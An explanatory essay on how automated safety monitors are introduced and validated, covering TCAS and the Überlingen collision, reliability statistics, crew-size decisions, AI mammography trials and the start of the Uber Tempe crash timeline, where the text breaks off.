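Congress lost patience after an airliner and a small private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, killing 82 people. In December 1987 it passed a law requiring TCAS II on every airliner with more than 30 seats by the end of 1991, a deadline it later extended by two years. TCAS II entered regular service in June 1990, and the FAA and authorities abroad kept monitoring the equipment as more airlines installed it. The first major revision, in 1993, reduced nuisance alerts at low altitude and when aircraft were levelling off.

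The benefit of TCAS also depended on the equipment in other aircraft. A 1983 safety study cited by GAO estimated that an aircraft without TCAS would have one near-collision in every 100,000 flight hours. TCAS II alone would reduce the rate to one in 236,000 hours. If every other aircraft also reported its altitude, the rate would fall to one in 1.9 million. The FAA therefore required altitude-reporting transponders in more of the country's airspace.

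According to the FAA booklet, safety studies predicted that TCAS II would also cause a few near-collisions, but that the total would be less than 10% of what it would have been without the system. Regulators accepted that trade-off. The 1996 collision between a Saudi airliner and a Kazakh aircraft near Delhi, which killed 349 people, added to the pressure for a worldwide rule. From January 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, required the system on turbine aircraft with more than 30 passenger seats or a take-off weight above 15 tonnes. Two years later it extended the rule to smaller turbine aircraft.

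### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Six months before that mandate, two aircraft with working TCAS collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. One was a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, most of them children. The other was a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Both were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths.

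Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, was responsible for that airspace. One controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus towards another airport. Ongoing maintenance had disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen and disrupted the telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict developing and repeatedly tried to call him, but could not get through.

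The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radio recordings and radar. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) includes this sequence:

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller begins an order to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend" |
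| 29 | Controller repeats the order | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew report a TCAS descent by radio |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |

The Tupolev's crew had two incompatible instructions. One pilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they continued to descend. The controller had noticed the conflict too late and did not know about either advisory. Flight International reported that when he repeated his order, he also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, at 2 o'clock, when it was at about 10 o'clock. He then turned back to the Airbus.

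The Boeing's pilots switched off the autopilot two seconds after their advisory and descended as instructed. They reported this to Zurich 23 seconds after the advisory, but the controller did not take in the message. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

At that moment the Tupolev was 1,110 feet below its original altitude. The aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had ignored TCAS and stayed level, or if the Tupolev's crew had obeyed it. Either the controller or TCAS could have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed the same one.

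The BFU named the Tupolev crew's descent and the controller's late order as immediate causes of the collision, but it also found that the international and national rules on TCAS, and the instructions from its manufacturer and the airlines, were incomplete and partly contradictory. A controller and TCAS had also given conflicting instructions in January 2001, when a Japan Airlines crew followed the controller's order to descend although TCAS advised a climb, and nearly hit another of the airline's aircraft. The last-moment manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

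ICAO clarified its procedures in 2003. A pilot must now follow a resolution advisory at once, even against the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre opposite to the advisory. The pilot reports the advisory as soon as possible, and the controller then stops issuing instructions that would change the aircraft's flight path until the crew report that the conflict is over. TCAS still only advises, but its advice takes precedence over a controller's instruction, which makes sense because its measurements are more recent than the controller's radar picture and it has already coordinated a compatible manoeuvre with the other aircraft.

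The BFU also blamed Skyguide's management, which for years had tolerated a single controller working at night. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the company accepted criticism of its training and safety management. In February 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision went to the controller's home and killed him. In September 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent manslaughter and acquitted four others. Three of those convicted, all managers, received suspended prison sentences, and the fourth was fined.

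### Why the advisories never reversed

TCAS could reverse a resolution advisory in some circumstances. If it had told the Tupolev to descend and the Boeing to climb, both crews would probably have complied, since the Tupolev was already descending and the Boeing's pilots were following TCAS. Kuchar and Drumm explain why TCAS did not reverse its advisories.

Only the aircraft with the lower transponder number, the Tupolev, could start a reversal. Its TCAS was designed to assume that the pilots would follow the advisory to climb, so it did not take into account its own altitude readings showing that they were descending. It kept projecting a climb, and until the last few seconds that projection showed adequate separation.

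Giving the Boeing priority would probably not have helped. Its TCAS would have predicted a collision, but the software could reverse an advisory only if the aircraft were at least 100 feet apart vertically. The designers had added this condition to prevent reversals just as two aircraft were crossing in altitude. At Überlingen, both aircraft were descending and stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude.

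A reversal is also risky, because pilots may respond to it just as the situation changes again. The designers' caution was reasonable for encounters where both crews obeyed, but it failed because they had not allowed enough for a crew that did the opposite.

### What pilots do with the advice

After Überlingen, the FAA asked MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to monitor TCAS in the airspace around Boston. Between June 2005 and January 2006 the laboratory recorded 1,725 resolution advisories, about one for every 116 flight hours. Kuchar and Drumm report how pilots responded to those that called for a climb:

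| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Within 5 seconds, reaching 1,500 feet a minute | 13% |
| Right direction, but slower or weaker | 63% |
| Opposite direction | 24% |

Only about one response in eight matched the assumption in the software. The pilots in NASA's simulators had shown that five seconds was possible, but the Boston pilots were often in a different situation. In good weather, controllers there may let pilots keep clear of other aircraft by sight, for instance when landing on parallel runways. TCAS has no information about that arrangement, so it may issue an advisory about an aircraft the pilot is already watching, and the pilot may treat it as a nuisance alarm. That would explain many of the weak and opposite responses without assuming that the pilots were careless.

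A pilot who acts against a TCAS advisory may be watching the wrong aircraft, or the other crew may be following their own advisory. In Lincoln Laboratory's simulations of European traffic, TCAS reduced the risk of a near-collision to about 2% of its original level when both crews responded properly, but only to 23% when one did not respond. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, estimated that encounters resembling Überlingen occurred more than 50 times a year in Europe and could cause a collision every four years.

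### Changes to the software

Engineers addressed the problem in version 7.1 of the TCAS software, whose standard appeared in 2008. This version compares the aircraft's recent vertical movement with the advisory. If the pilot is doing the opposite of what the advisory instructs, the software bases its prediction on the aircraft's actual movement. The revision also removed the 100-foot condition in encounters where one aircraft follows another up or down.

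Lincoln Laboratory simulated this change in encounters where one crew disobeyed its advisory. The change increased separation in 92% of the cases it affected, prevented a near-collision in 22%, and caused one in 2%. The new software would have reversed the advisories at Überlingen, whichever aircraft had priority.

Version 7.1 corrected another misleading phrase. When a pilot needed to climb or descend more slowly, TCAS had been announcing "adjust vertical speed, adjust", and some pilots increased their vertical speed instead. The new instruction is "level off, level off". More than twenty years after the prototype trials, designers were still replacing advisories that left the pilot to work out the direction. *Appreciating Value* (Rosenkrans, 2011) reports that about 25,000 TCAS units were then in use worldwide, so the old and new versions had to operate alongside each other. From December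 2015, Europe required version 7.1 on all aircraft covered by its mandate.

### Letting the autopilot respond

Pilots have traditionally switched off the autopilot and followed a TCAS resolution advisory by hand. In 2009 European regulators certified an Airbus system, first on the A380, that lets the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. On aircraft with this system, TCAS still issues the same advisory, but the autopilot follows it by default. The pilots watch and can disconnect the autopilot at any time.

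In the 24-second encounter, an autopilot that responds after 1 second instead of 5 gains another 100 feet of height. An autopilot can also avoid overreacting. According to the FAA booklet, pilots in the early years often moved much further than the 300 feet or so that most advisories required, which disrupted traffic above and below them. The autopilot would also have followed the climb advisory at Überlingen if the crew had left it engaged. But a crew who trusted the controller more than the advisory could still have disconnected it, so crews still need a rule about whom to obey.

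The veto gives pilots some protection if TCAS directs them towards terrain or an aircraft that it cannot detect. But they have only a few seconds to notice, and may stop checking the advisories if they are almost always right. Airbus has since offered the function on other models, but many airliners still rely on pilots to fly the manoeuvre by hand.

The argument for automatic action is stronger for an aircraft with no pilot on board. Lincoln Laboratory simulated TCAS on the Global Hawk, a large military drone flown over a remote link. Collision risk rose sharply when the delay in responding exceeded 10 to 15 seconds, and with long delays, flying with TCAS could be more dangerous than flying without it.

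### ACAS X in 2026

Lincoln Laboratory and its partners have been developing ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS, for the FAA since the late 2000s. TCAS first predicts whether a collision is likely and then chooses a manoeuvre. Kuchar and Drumm had suggested combining these steps, so that the system would issue an alert only when it was both necessary and likely to work.

ACAS X does this with a table computed in advance. Engineers assign a very large penalty to a near-collision and smaller penalties to issuing or changing an alert. For each combination of relative altitude, vertical speeds and time to closest approach, a computer calculates which advisory has the lowest expected penalty. In flight, the system estimates the current situation and looks up the corresponding advisory. The calculation treats the pilot's delay and the other aircraft's future movement as uncertain, whereas the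 TCAS projections assumed the pilot would respond after five seconds.

The designers aimed to reduce both collisions and unnecessary alerts, and in simulations ACAS X did better than TCAS on both. But an engineer can trace a TCAS advisory through written rules, while an ACAS X advisory comes from a table with millions of entries. Checking ACAS X therefore relies even more on simulating very large numbers of encounters.

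Standards bodies published the requirements for the airliner version in 2018. That version uses the same cockpit displays and kinds of advisory as TCAS and can coordinate with it, so airlines do not all have to change at once. In 2026 most airliners still carry TCAS II, and no worldwide rule requires airlines to replace it. A separate version for large drones, with a standard published in 2020, can also recommend turns and lets the aircraft respond without waiting for its remote pilot.

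## The evidence needed before a human watcher is removed

Once a machine can detect a danger, an organisation has a reason to stop paying someone to watch for it. Airlines removed the flight engineer, a third crew member who monitored the aircraft's systems. Breast screening programmes are now considering removing one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. In both cases people have disagreed about how to show that the machine, or the smaller team, would catch what the larger team had caught.

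### Four stages of introduction

Organisations often introduce an automated monitor in stages, so that each stage produces evidence for the next.

| Stage | What people do | What it can show | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Work as before, without seeing the output | Whether the monitor copes with live data, and how often it disagrees with people | How people will respond to it |
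| Advice beside a full watch | Watch as before, and see the output | How well people and monitor do together | How the monitor would do with fewer people |
| Reduced watch | Fewer people watch, or they check fewer cases | Whether the smaller team misses more | How the monitor would do alone |
| Removal | Nobody watches routinely | How the monitor does alone, if its misses come to light | Misses that nobody discovers |

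Shadow mode is safe, and it can reveal problems that tests on old data do not. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a Google system that did well on 115,973 stored British mammograms. When researchers ran it silently on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites, they had to recalibrate the system's threshold because the new data differed so much from the old. The live run was too small to measure misses precisely, since at the detection rate in the stored data it would include only about 70 cancers.

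Disagreements in shadow mode are also hard to score. If the software flags a woman whom no radiologist recalls, she gets no further tests, and nobody knows whether the software was right unless a cancer appears later. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, avoided this problem. Two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result, but a high AI score sent the case to a joint review even if neither had flagged it. The researchers could then calculate what one radiologist and the AI would have found together, while every woman still had two human readers.

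People who see a monitor's advice correct some of its mistakes, so good joint results may hide a poor monitor. An organisation that plans to remove the people has to record every case in which they caught something the monitor missed. It also has to track whether they check less after a year of good advice than they did in the first month.

Removing the human watcher often also removes the means of discovering what the monitor misses. A screening programme can still count the cancers that appear between screenings, and a plant can have a person review a random sample of cases. Without such a check, a fall in alarms could mean either that there are fewer dangers or that the monitor is missing more of them.

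### The rule of three

Suppose a monitor has handled n cases without a failure. Its failure rate could still be above zero, because a monitor that fails rarely will often get through n cases by luck. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

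(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 cases without a failure, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The same rule works for hours of operation:

| Claim: at most one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 units running day and night |
|---|---|---|
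| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| 1 million hours | 3 million | 4 months |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342 years |

One failure during the test raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the test must run over 50% longer to support the same claim.

The last row of the table is a real requirement in civil aviation, where rules call for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours from critical aircraft systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessively strict, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But the fleet would fly only about 100 million hours in its whole life. Even with no failures, that record could only show that the rate is below about 3 per 100 million hours, which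 is 30 times the required limit.

An automated monitor can miss a danger only when there is one, so safe hours provide no evidence about its miss rate. The plant's pressure vessel is in danger for 4 hours a year. To show that its alarm misses fewer than 1 danger in 1,000, the plant would need 3,000 detections without a miss. If each dangerous hour counts as one test, that would take 750 years. Engineers can simulate dangers instead, but only the kinds they have thought of.

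### What can make up for missing trials

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem through Bayesian statistics, which combines an observer's earlier beliefs with new evidence. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derived the probability that a program will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for the next 1,000 hours without failing, and only a 9% chance of doing so for the next 10,000.

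An observer who already strongly believes the program is reliable will end with a higher estimate of its reliability, but the test adds almost nothing to that estimate. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone who thinks the program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing will raise that figure to only 1,001,000 hours after a perfect 1,000-hour test. Because nearly all her confidence has to come from sources other than the test, Littlewood and Strigini examined what those sources could be.

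One possible form of evidence is the developer's record. If a method has produced 10 successful systems out of 10, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the next one will succeed is 11/12. A 1 in 12 chance of falling short is far too high for a system that could crash an aircraft. The calculation also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

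Several teams can each write a version of a program, and the versions can vote on the output. This helps, but much less than it would if the versions failed independently, because an input that one version gets wrong is probably a hard one that others will get wrong too. Mathematical proof can establish that a program matches its specification, but the specification may not match the world. A company can also change a trusted design in small steps, but each change may introduce a new fault, and the only direct evidence against this is another long run without failure.

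Finding and fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause failures most often are the first to appear. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, testing for nearly 12 times as long made the average time between failures only 3.6 times longer.

They concluded that all these kinds of evidence together would support somewhat stronger claims than testing alone, but nowhere near a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Regulators have accepted that gap. The guidance for certifying airliner software relied on good development practice and set no numerical limit on software errors, because no method could verify one. *Design for Validation* quotes an official of the British Civil Aviation Authority who acknowledged that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

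Engineers can instead design the whole system so that no single part has to be that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear power guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Engineers can test for a failure rate of one in 10,000 with about 30,000 simulated demands, and the plant needs separate protection for the remaining failures.

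A human watcher can be part of that separate protection. Suppose a monitor misses 1 danger in 1,000, and its supervisor catches nine out of ten of those. Together they miss 1 in 10,000. Without her, the monitor would have to miss a tenth as many dangers to be as safe, and proving that it did would take ten times as many trials. But if she catches only a third of the misses, as people did in the flight simulator when the automation's reliability stayed constant, removing her makes misses only 1.5 times as common. An organisation therefore needs to measure how much its watchers catch now, which may be much less than their job descriptions imply.

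### The flight engineer

Pan American added flight engineers to the crews of its flying boats in 1935. The engineers looked after the engines and other systems in flight and could repair the aircraft at remote stops. From 1948 an American rule required a flight engineer on every airliner certified for a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight limit with an assessment of crew workload and certified two new short-range jets, the DC-9 and the BAC-111, for a crew of two pilots.

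The Boeing 737 followed in 1967, but the pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), wanted a third person in the cockpit. An arbitration panel sided with the pilots at United Airlines, and Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner* reports that United flew its 737s with three people until 1981. Other airlines flew the 737 with two. At Wien, an Alaskan airline, a dispute over the third seat led to a strike that lasted from 1977 to 1979.

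The dispute reached a crisis over the DC-9-80, which the FAA certified for two pilots in 1980, and Boeing's planned 757 and 767. Computers on the Boeing aircraft would monitor the engines, fuel, hydraulics and electrical supply, and list any faults on a screen between the pilots. An agreement with the union averted a pilots' walkout in March 1981, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. President Reagan then appointed a three-member task force to examine whether two pilots were enough.

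*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) set out the arguments for and against a third cockpit crew member. The unions argued that a third person helped look for traffic, caught the pilots' errors, dealt with distractions, and could assist if a pilot collapsed. They also doubted that the new electronics would be as reliable as the manufacturers claimed. The manufacturers and airlines answered that automation had left the third person with too little to do, and that a bored crew member would distract the others.

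The task force compared the accident records of American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980:

| | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The smaller crews look safer by three of these measures and more dangerous by the fourth, partly because their flights averaged less than an hour, compared with nearly two hours for the larger crews. McLucas and colleagues preferred to count departures, since most accidents happen near airports. Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747 explained most of it.

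Other records gave conflicting evidence. Two-person crews reported flying at the wrong altitude more often, but the reports were voluntary and many did not give the crew size. Three-person crews reported more near-collisions per departure. When a three-person crew saw the other aircraft in time to avoid it, the third person had seen it first in 37% of cases, close to the one-third expected if all three were equally good at spotting aircraft. The third person had warned the pilot of the deviation in only two of 12 landing accidents with a third person on board.

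McLucas and colleagues unanimously found the DC-9-80 safe with two pilots, and concluded that the 757, 767 and Airbus A310 potentially could be too. They wrote that a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety". They based this partly on 19 million departures by two-person jets over more than 14 years, far more operating experience than most new monitoring systems have.

Even so, the data were too sparse to show a moderate difference. At 1.46 crew-related accidents per million departures, 19 million departures produce about 28 such accidents, and that count is compatible with a true rate from a third lower to 45% higher. The task force also mentioned that American airlines had no fatal accident in more than four million flights in 1980. By the rule of three, that record shows only that the rate was probably below 0.75 per million, and the usual rate was already between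 zero and one.

ALPA had asked for simulator tests that directly compared two-person and three-person crews. McLucas and colleagues rejected this because differences in training, procedures and personality would probably hide the effect of crew size. That may have been true of a small experiment, but it left the decision to be based on accident records, which had the same weakness. They did recommend using simulators more in certification and including ordinary airline pilots alongside test pilots.

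The accident record since then has not supported the unions' fears. The 767 and 757 entered service with two pilots in the early 1980s, a two-pilot version of the 747 followed in 1989, and airlines gradually retired the aircraft that needed an engineer. The rate of fatal airline accidents fell severalfold over the same decades. Terrain warnings, TCAS, better engines and better training probably account for much of that fall, so it does not show that smaller crews are safer. But it does make it unlikely that removing the engineer did great harm.

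Extra people can still be valuable in an unusual emergency. In November 2010 an engine of a Qantas A380 broke apart after take-off from Singapore and damaged many other systems. The alerting system produced so many messages that the crew needed about 50 minutes to work through them. Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit, two of them for a check flight, and the aircraft landed safely. A two-pilot crew might also have landed safely, but with less time for anything except the messages.

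### One pilot at the controls

Manufacturers have since proposed going further. In *extended minimum-crew operations* (eMCOs), one pilot would fly the cruise alone while the other rested. In *single-pilot operations* (SiPOs), only one pilot would be on board or available for the whole flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to assess the risks of both, and they completed the work in June 2025 with *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025).

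AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports the researchers' conclusion that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot would be as safe as two in current cockpits. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the main problems as incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking between pilots. EASA paused its work towards approval and called for further research and new cockpit technology. Large airliners must therefore still have two pilots in 2026.

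EASA holds that the evidence does not establish that one pilot is as safe as two, which is a weaker claim than that one pilot is more dangerous. The 1981 task force also lacked proof that a crew of two was as safe as a crew of three, but it approved the smaller crew. The outcomes differed partly because the side that has to provide proof usually loses when data are sparse, and the burden of proof was different in each case. McLucas and colleagues looked for evidence that a third person made flights safer and did not find it, while EASA wanted evidence that removing the second would do no harm.

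The stricter demand is reasonable because two-person jets had carried passengers for years before 1981, whereas no airline has a comparable record with one pilot. Cutting the crew from three to two also left a second pilot to notice mistakes or take over if the other collapsed. McLucas and colleagues counted 59 incapacitations on American airliners from 1971 to 1980, none of which led to a fatal accident.

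Their count can be used to estimate roughly how reliable a replacement for the second pilot would have to be. Ten of the 59 cases occurred on two-person aircraft, a rate of at least one per 1.7 million flight hours, or one per 3.4 million hours for each pilot. If the loss of a lone pilot had to meet the standard of one catastrophe in a billion hours, the system that took over could fail in no more than about 1 case in 300. Engineers could test whether a system meets that limit with about 900 trials without a failure. The calculation leaves out drowsiness, which is much more common and harder to detect, and the errors a second pilot would have pointed out. Nobody has comparable figures for either.

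### Computer-aided detection

Mammography shows the risk of relying on tests of the machine alone. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first *computer-aided detection* (CAD) system for mammograms. The radiologist read the images, the software marked suspicious spots, and the radiologist looked again before deciding. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so CAD seemed to offer a cheap second look. In tests on old mammograms, it had marked many cancers that radiologists had missed. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for CAD in the early 2000s, and by 2008 radiologists used it on about three-quarters of the screening mammograms Medicare covered.

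In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of computer-aided detection (CAD) in ordinary practice, covering about 429,000 mammograms at 43 American facilities. At the seven facilities that introduced CAD during the study, the false-alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 12.8% and biopsies increased by nearly 20%, while the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms rose only from 4.15 to 4.20. The share of cancers detected rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but chance could explain that increase.

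In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues tested whether early software, film images and radiologists' inexperience with CAD could explain the earlier result. They compared digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, about 496,000 read with CAD and 130,000 without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms in both groups. They detected 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, and radiologists who had worked both ways missed more cancers when they used CAD.

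Neither study assigned women or radiologists at random, so unmeasured differences could have hidden a small benefit. But both studies were large, and under different conditions they found no sign of the improvement that had justified the spending. The early tests had shown that the software could mark missed cancers, but not that a radiologist would pick out the one useful mark among the many on harmless spots.

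### MASAI

European breast-screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram independently. Radiologists are scarce, and modern AI is much more accurate than early computer-aided detection (CAD), so researchers have begun to test whether AI could take over part of this double reading.

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that researchers assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

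Sánchez describes the trial's interim safety analysis, which checked that detection had not fallen among the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that in the full results, detection was 29% higher with AI, at 6.4 per 1,000 compared with 5.0, and the number of readings was 44% lower. That reduction implies that roughly seven out of eight women in the AI group had one human reading instead of two.

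Finding more cancers at screening does not prove that the smaller team missed fewer. For that, the researchers counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. Some of these grow too late for anyone to have seen them, but the rest are misses. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the comparison, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* gives the counts:

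| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| of which invasive | 75 | 89 |
| of which large | 38 | 48 |
| of which an aggressive subtype | 43 | 59 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 81% | 74% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI. An approximate 95% interval, calculated from the counts, runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to test whether replacing most second readings with AI would make misses much more common, and the result supports the claim that it did not. It does not establish that misses became rarer, and chance could also explain the differences in invasive, large and aggressive cancers.

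Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although randomisation should have given both groups about the same number. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the remaining 65 were probably found early and would otherwise have surfaced at the next screening or later. Others may be *overdiagnosis*, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. If all 65 were overdiagnosed, excluding them would lower the share of cancers found at screening in the AI group from 81% to about 77%.

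*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues against overdiagnosis as the explanation for the extra cancers, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. These features are encouraging, but slow-growing cancers that never cause harm can share them. The next screening round should help settle the question. If AI led to earlier diagnoses, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the women who were screened with AI in the first round.

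### PRAIM

The German PRAIM study was much larger but kept both human readers. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The software tagged the examinations it rated safest as "normal". It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist judged one of these harmless, an alert showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. The alert came only after she had formed her own opinion, so she could not simply wait for the AI's marks.

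In the AI group, where at least one of the two radiologists used the software, the estimated detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group. The increase was 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Radiologists recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group. The safety net appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer.

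These results depend heavily on statistical adjustment, because radiologists chose case by case whether to use the software. Some used it to read the examinations tagged "normal" and then switched to their usual program for the rest, which left more of the likely cancers in the control group. Before adjustment, detection was only about 8% higher with AI, and recalls were 16% higher instead of slightly lower. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis when they learned of this habit. They used simulations to choose the new method, and several other methods gave similar results, but random assignment would have avoided the problem.

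More than half of the extra detections were *ductal carcinoma in situ*, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct and in some women never will. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while that of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2. Eisemann and colleagues deferred the analysis of interval cancers until after two to three years of follow-up.

They also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal", which were 56.7% of the total. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. In the AI group, radiologists found cancer in only 20 women whose examinations were tagged "normal".

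That small number may make the software look more accurate than it is. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on one without a tag, so they may have overlooked cancers that the AI had also missed. Radiologists in the control group found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI had rated normal, or one in about 4,300, while those in the AI group found 20 among 154,891, or one in about 7,700. This comparison gives only weak support to the suspicion, because the groups had different readers and some radiologists in the control group may have seen the tag in their list of cases. But it is consistent with the Dratsch experiment, in which wrong AI suggestions misled even experienced radiologists.

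### Which readings remain

| | Women the AI rated low-risk | Other women |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One human reading instead of two | Two |
| PRAIM | Two | Two |
| PRAIM, calculated scenario | None | Two |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Two, with the removal of one calculated afterwards | Two, with the removal of one calculated afterwards |

MASAI is the only one of these studies that removed a human reading for some women, and every woman still had at least one. Eisemann and colleagues report that in ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI would have found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. None of the studies tested what happens when no radiologist looks at an image.

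The remaining reader's job may also change. In standard double reading, two people form separate opinions. In MASAI, most women had one reader, who worked with the AI's marks. If the AI failed to mark a cancer and the reader was reassured by the absence of a mark, there was no second radiologist to disagree. The trial measured results over less than two years of screening, so it could not show how radiologists would read after ten years with AI, or how well radiologists would read if they had never worked without it.

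Software updates weaken the evidence further. MASAI used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would halve the number of these cancers that get only one human reading. But both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, and a later update could perform worse. The manufacturer changed the AI models three times during the PRAIM study. A programme cannot run a new randomised trial for every version, so it has to decide how large a change requires new evidence and keep counting interval cancers.

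A trial that removed the last human reading would need to be very large. With 175 interval cancers, MASAI could not exclude an 18% increase in the interval cancer rate. To measure that rate to within about 10%, researchers would need roughly 850 interval cancers in each group, or about a million women in all. Germany's study shows that a national programme can gather data on that scale, but it would be at least two years before anyone knew whether the machine had missed more cancers than the radiologists.

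## Who is held responsible when monitoring fails

An organisation usually keeps a person beside a machine to catch what it misses while gathering evidence that the machine can work alone. If both miss the same danger, investigators and courts have to decide how much of the blame belongs to that person and how much to the people who designed the machine and the job. They had to do this after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

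### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg at 39 miles an hour as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. In the driver's seat was Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and the software and to take over in an emergency.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds from the car's data and its cameras:

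| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet away and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, soon predicted to stay in the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her | |
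| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | |
| about 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

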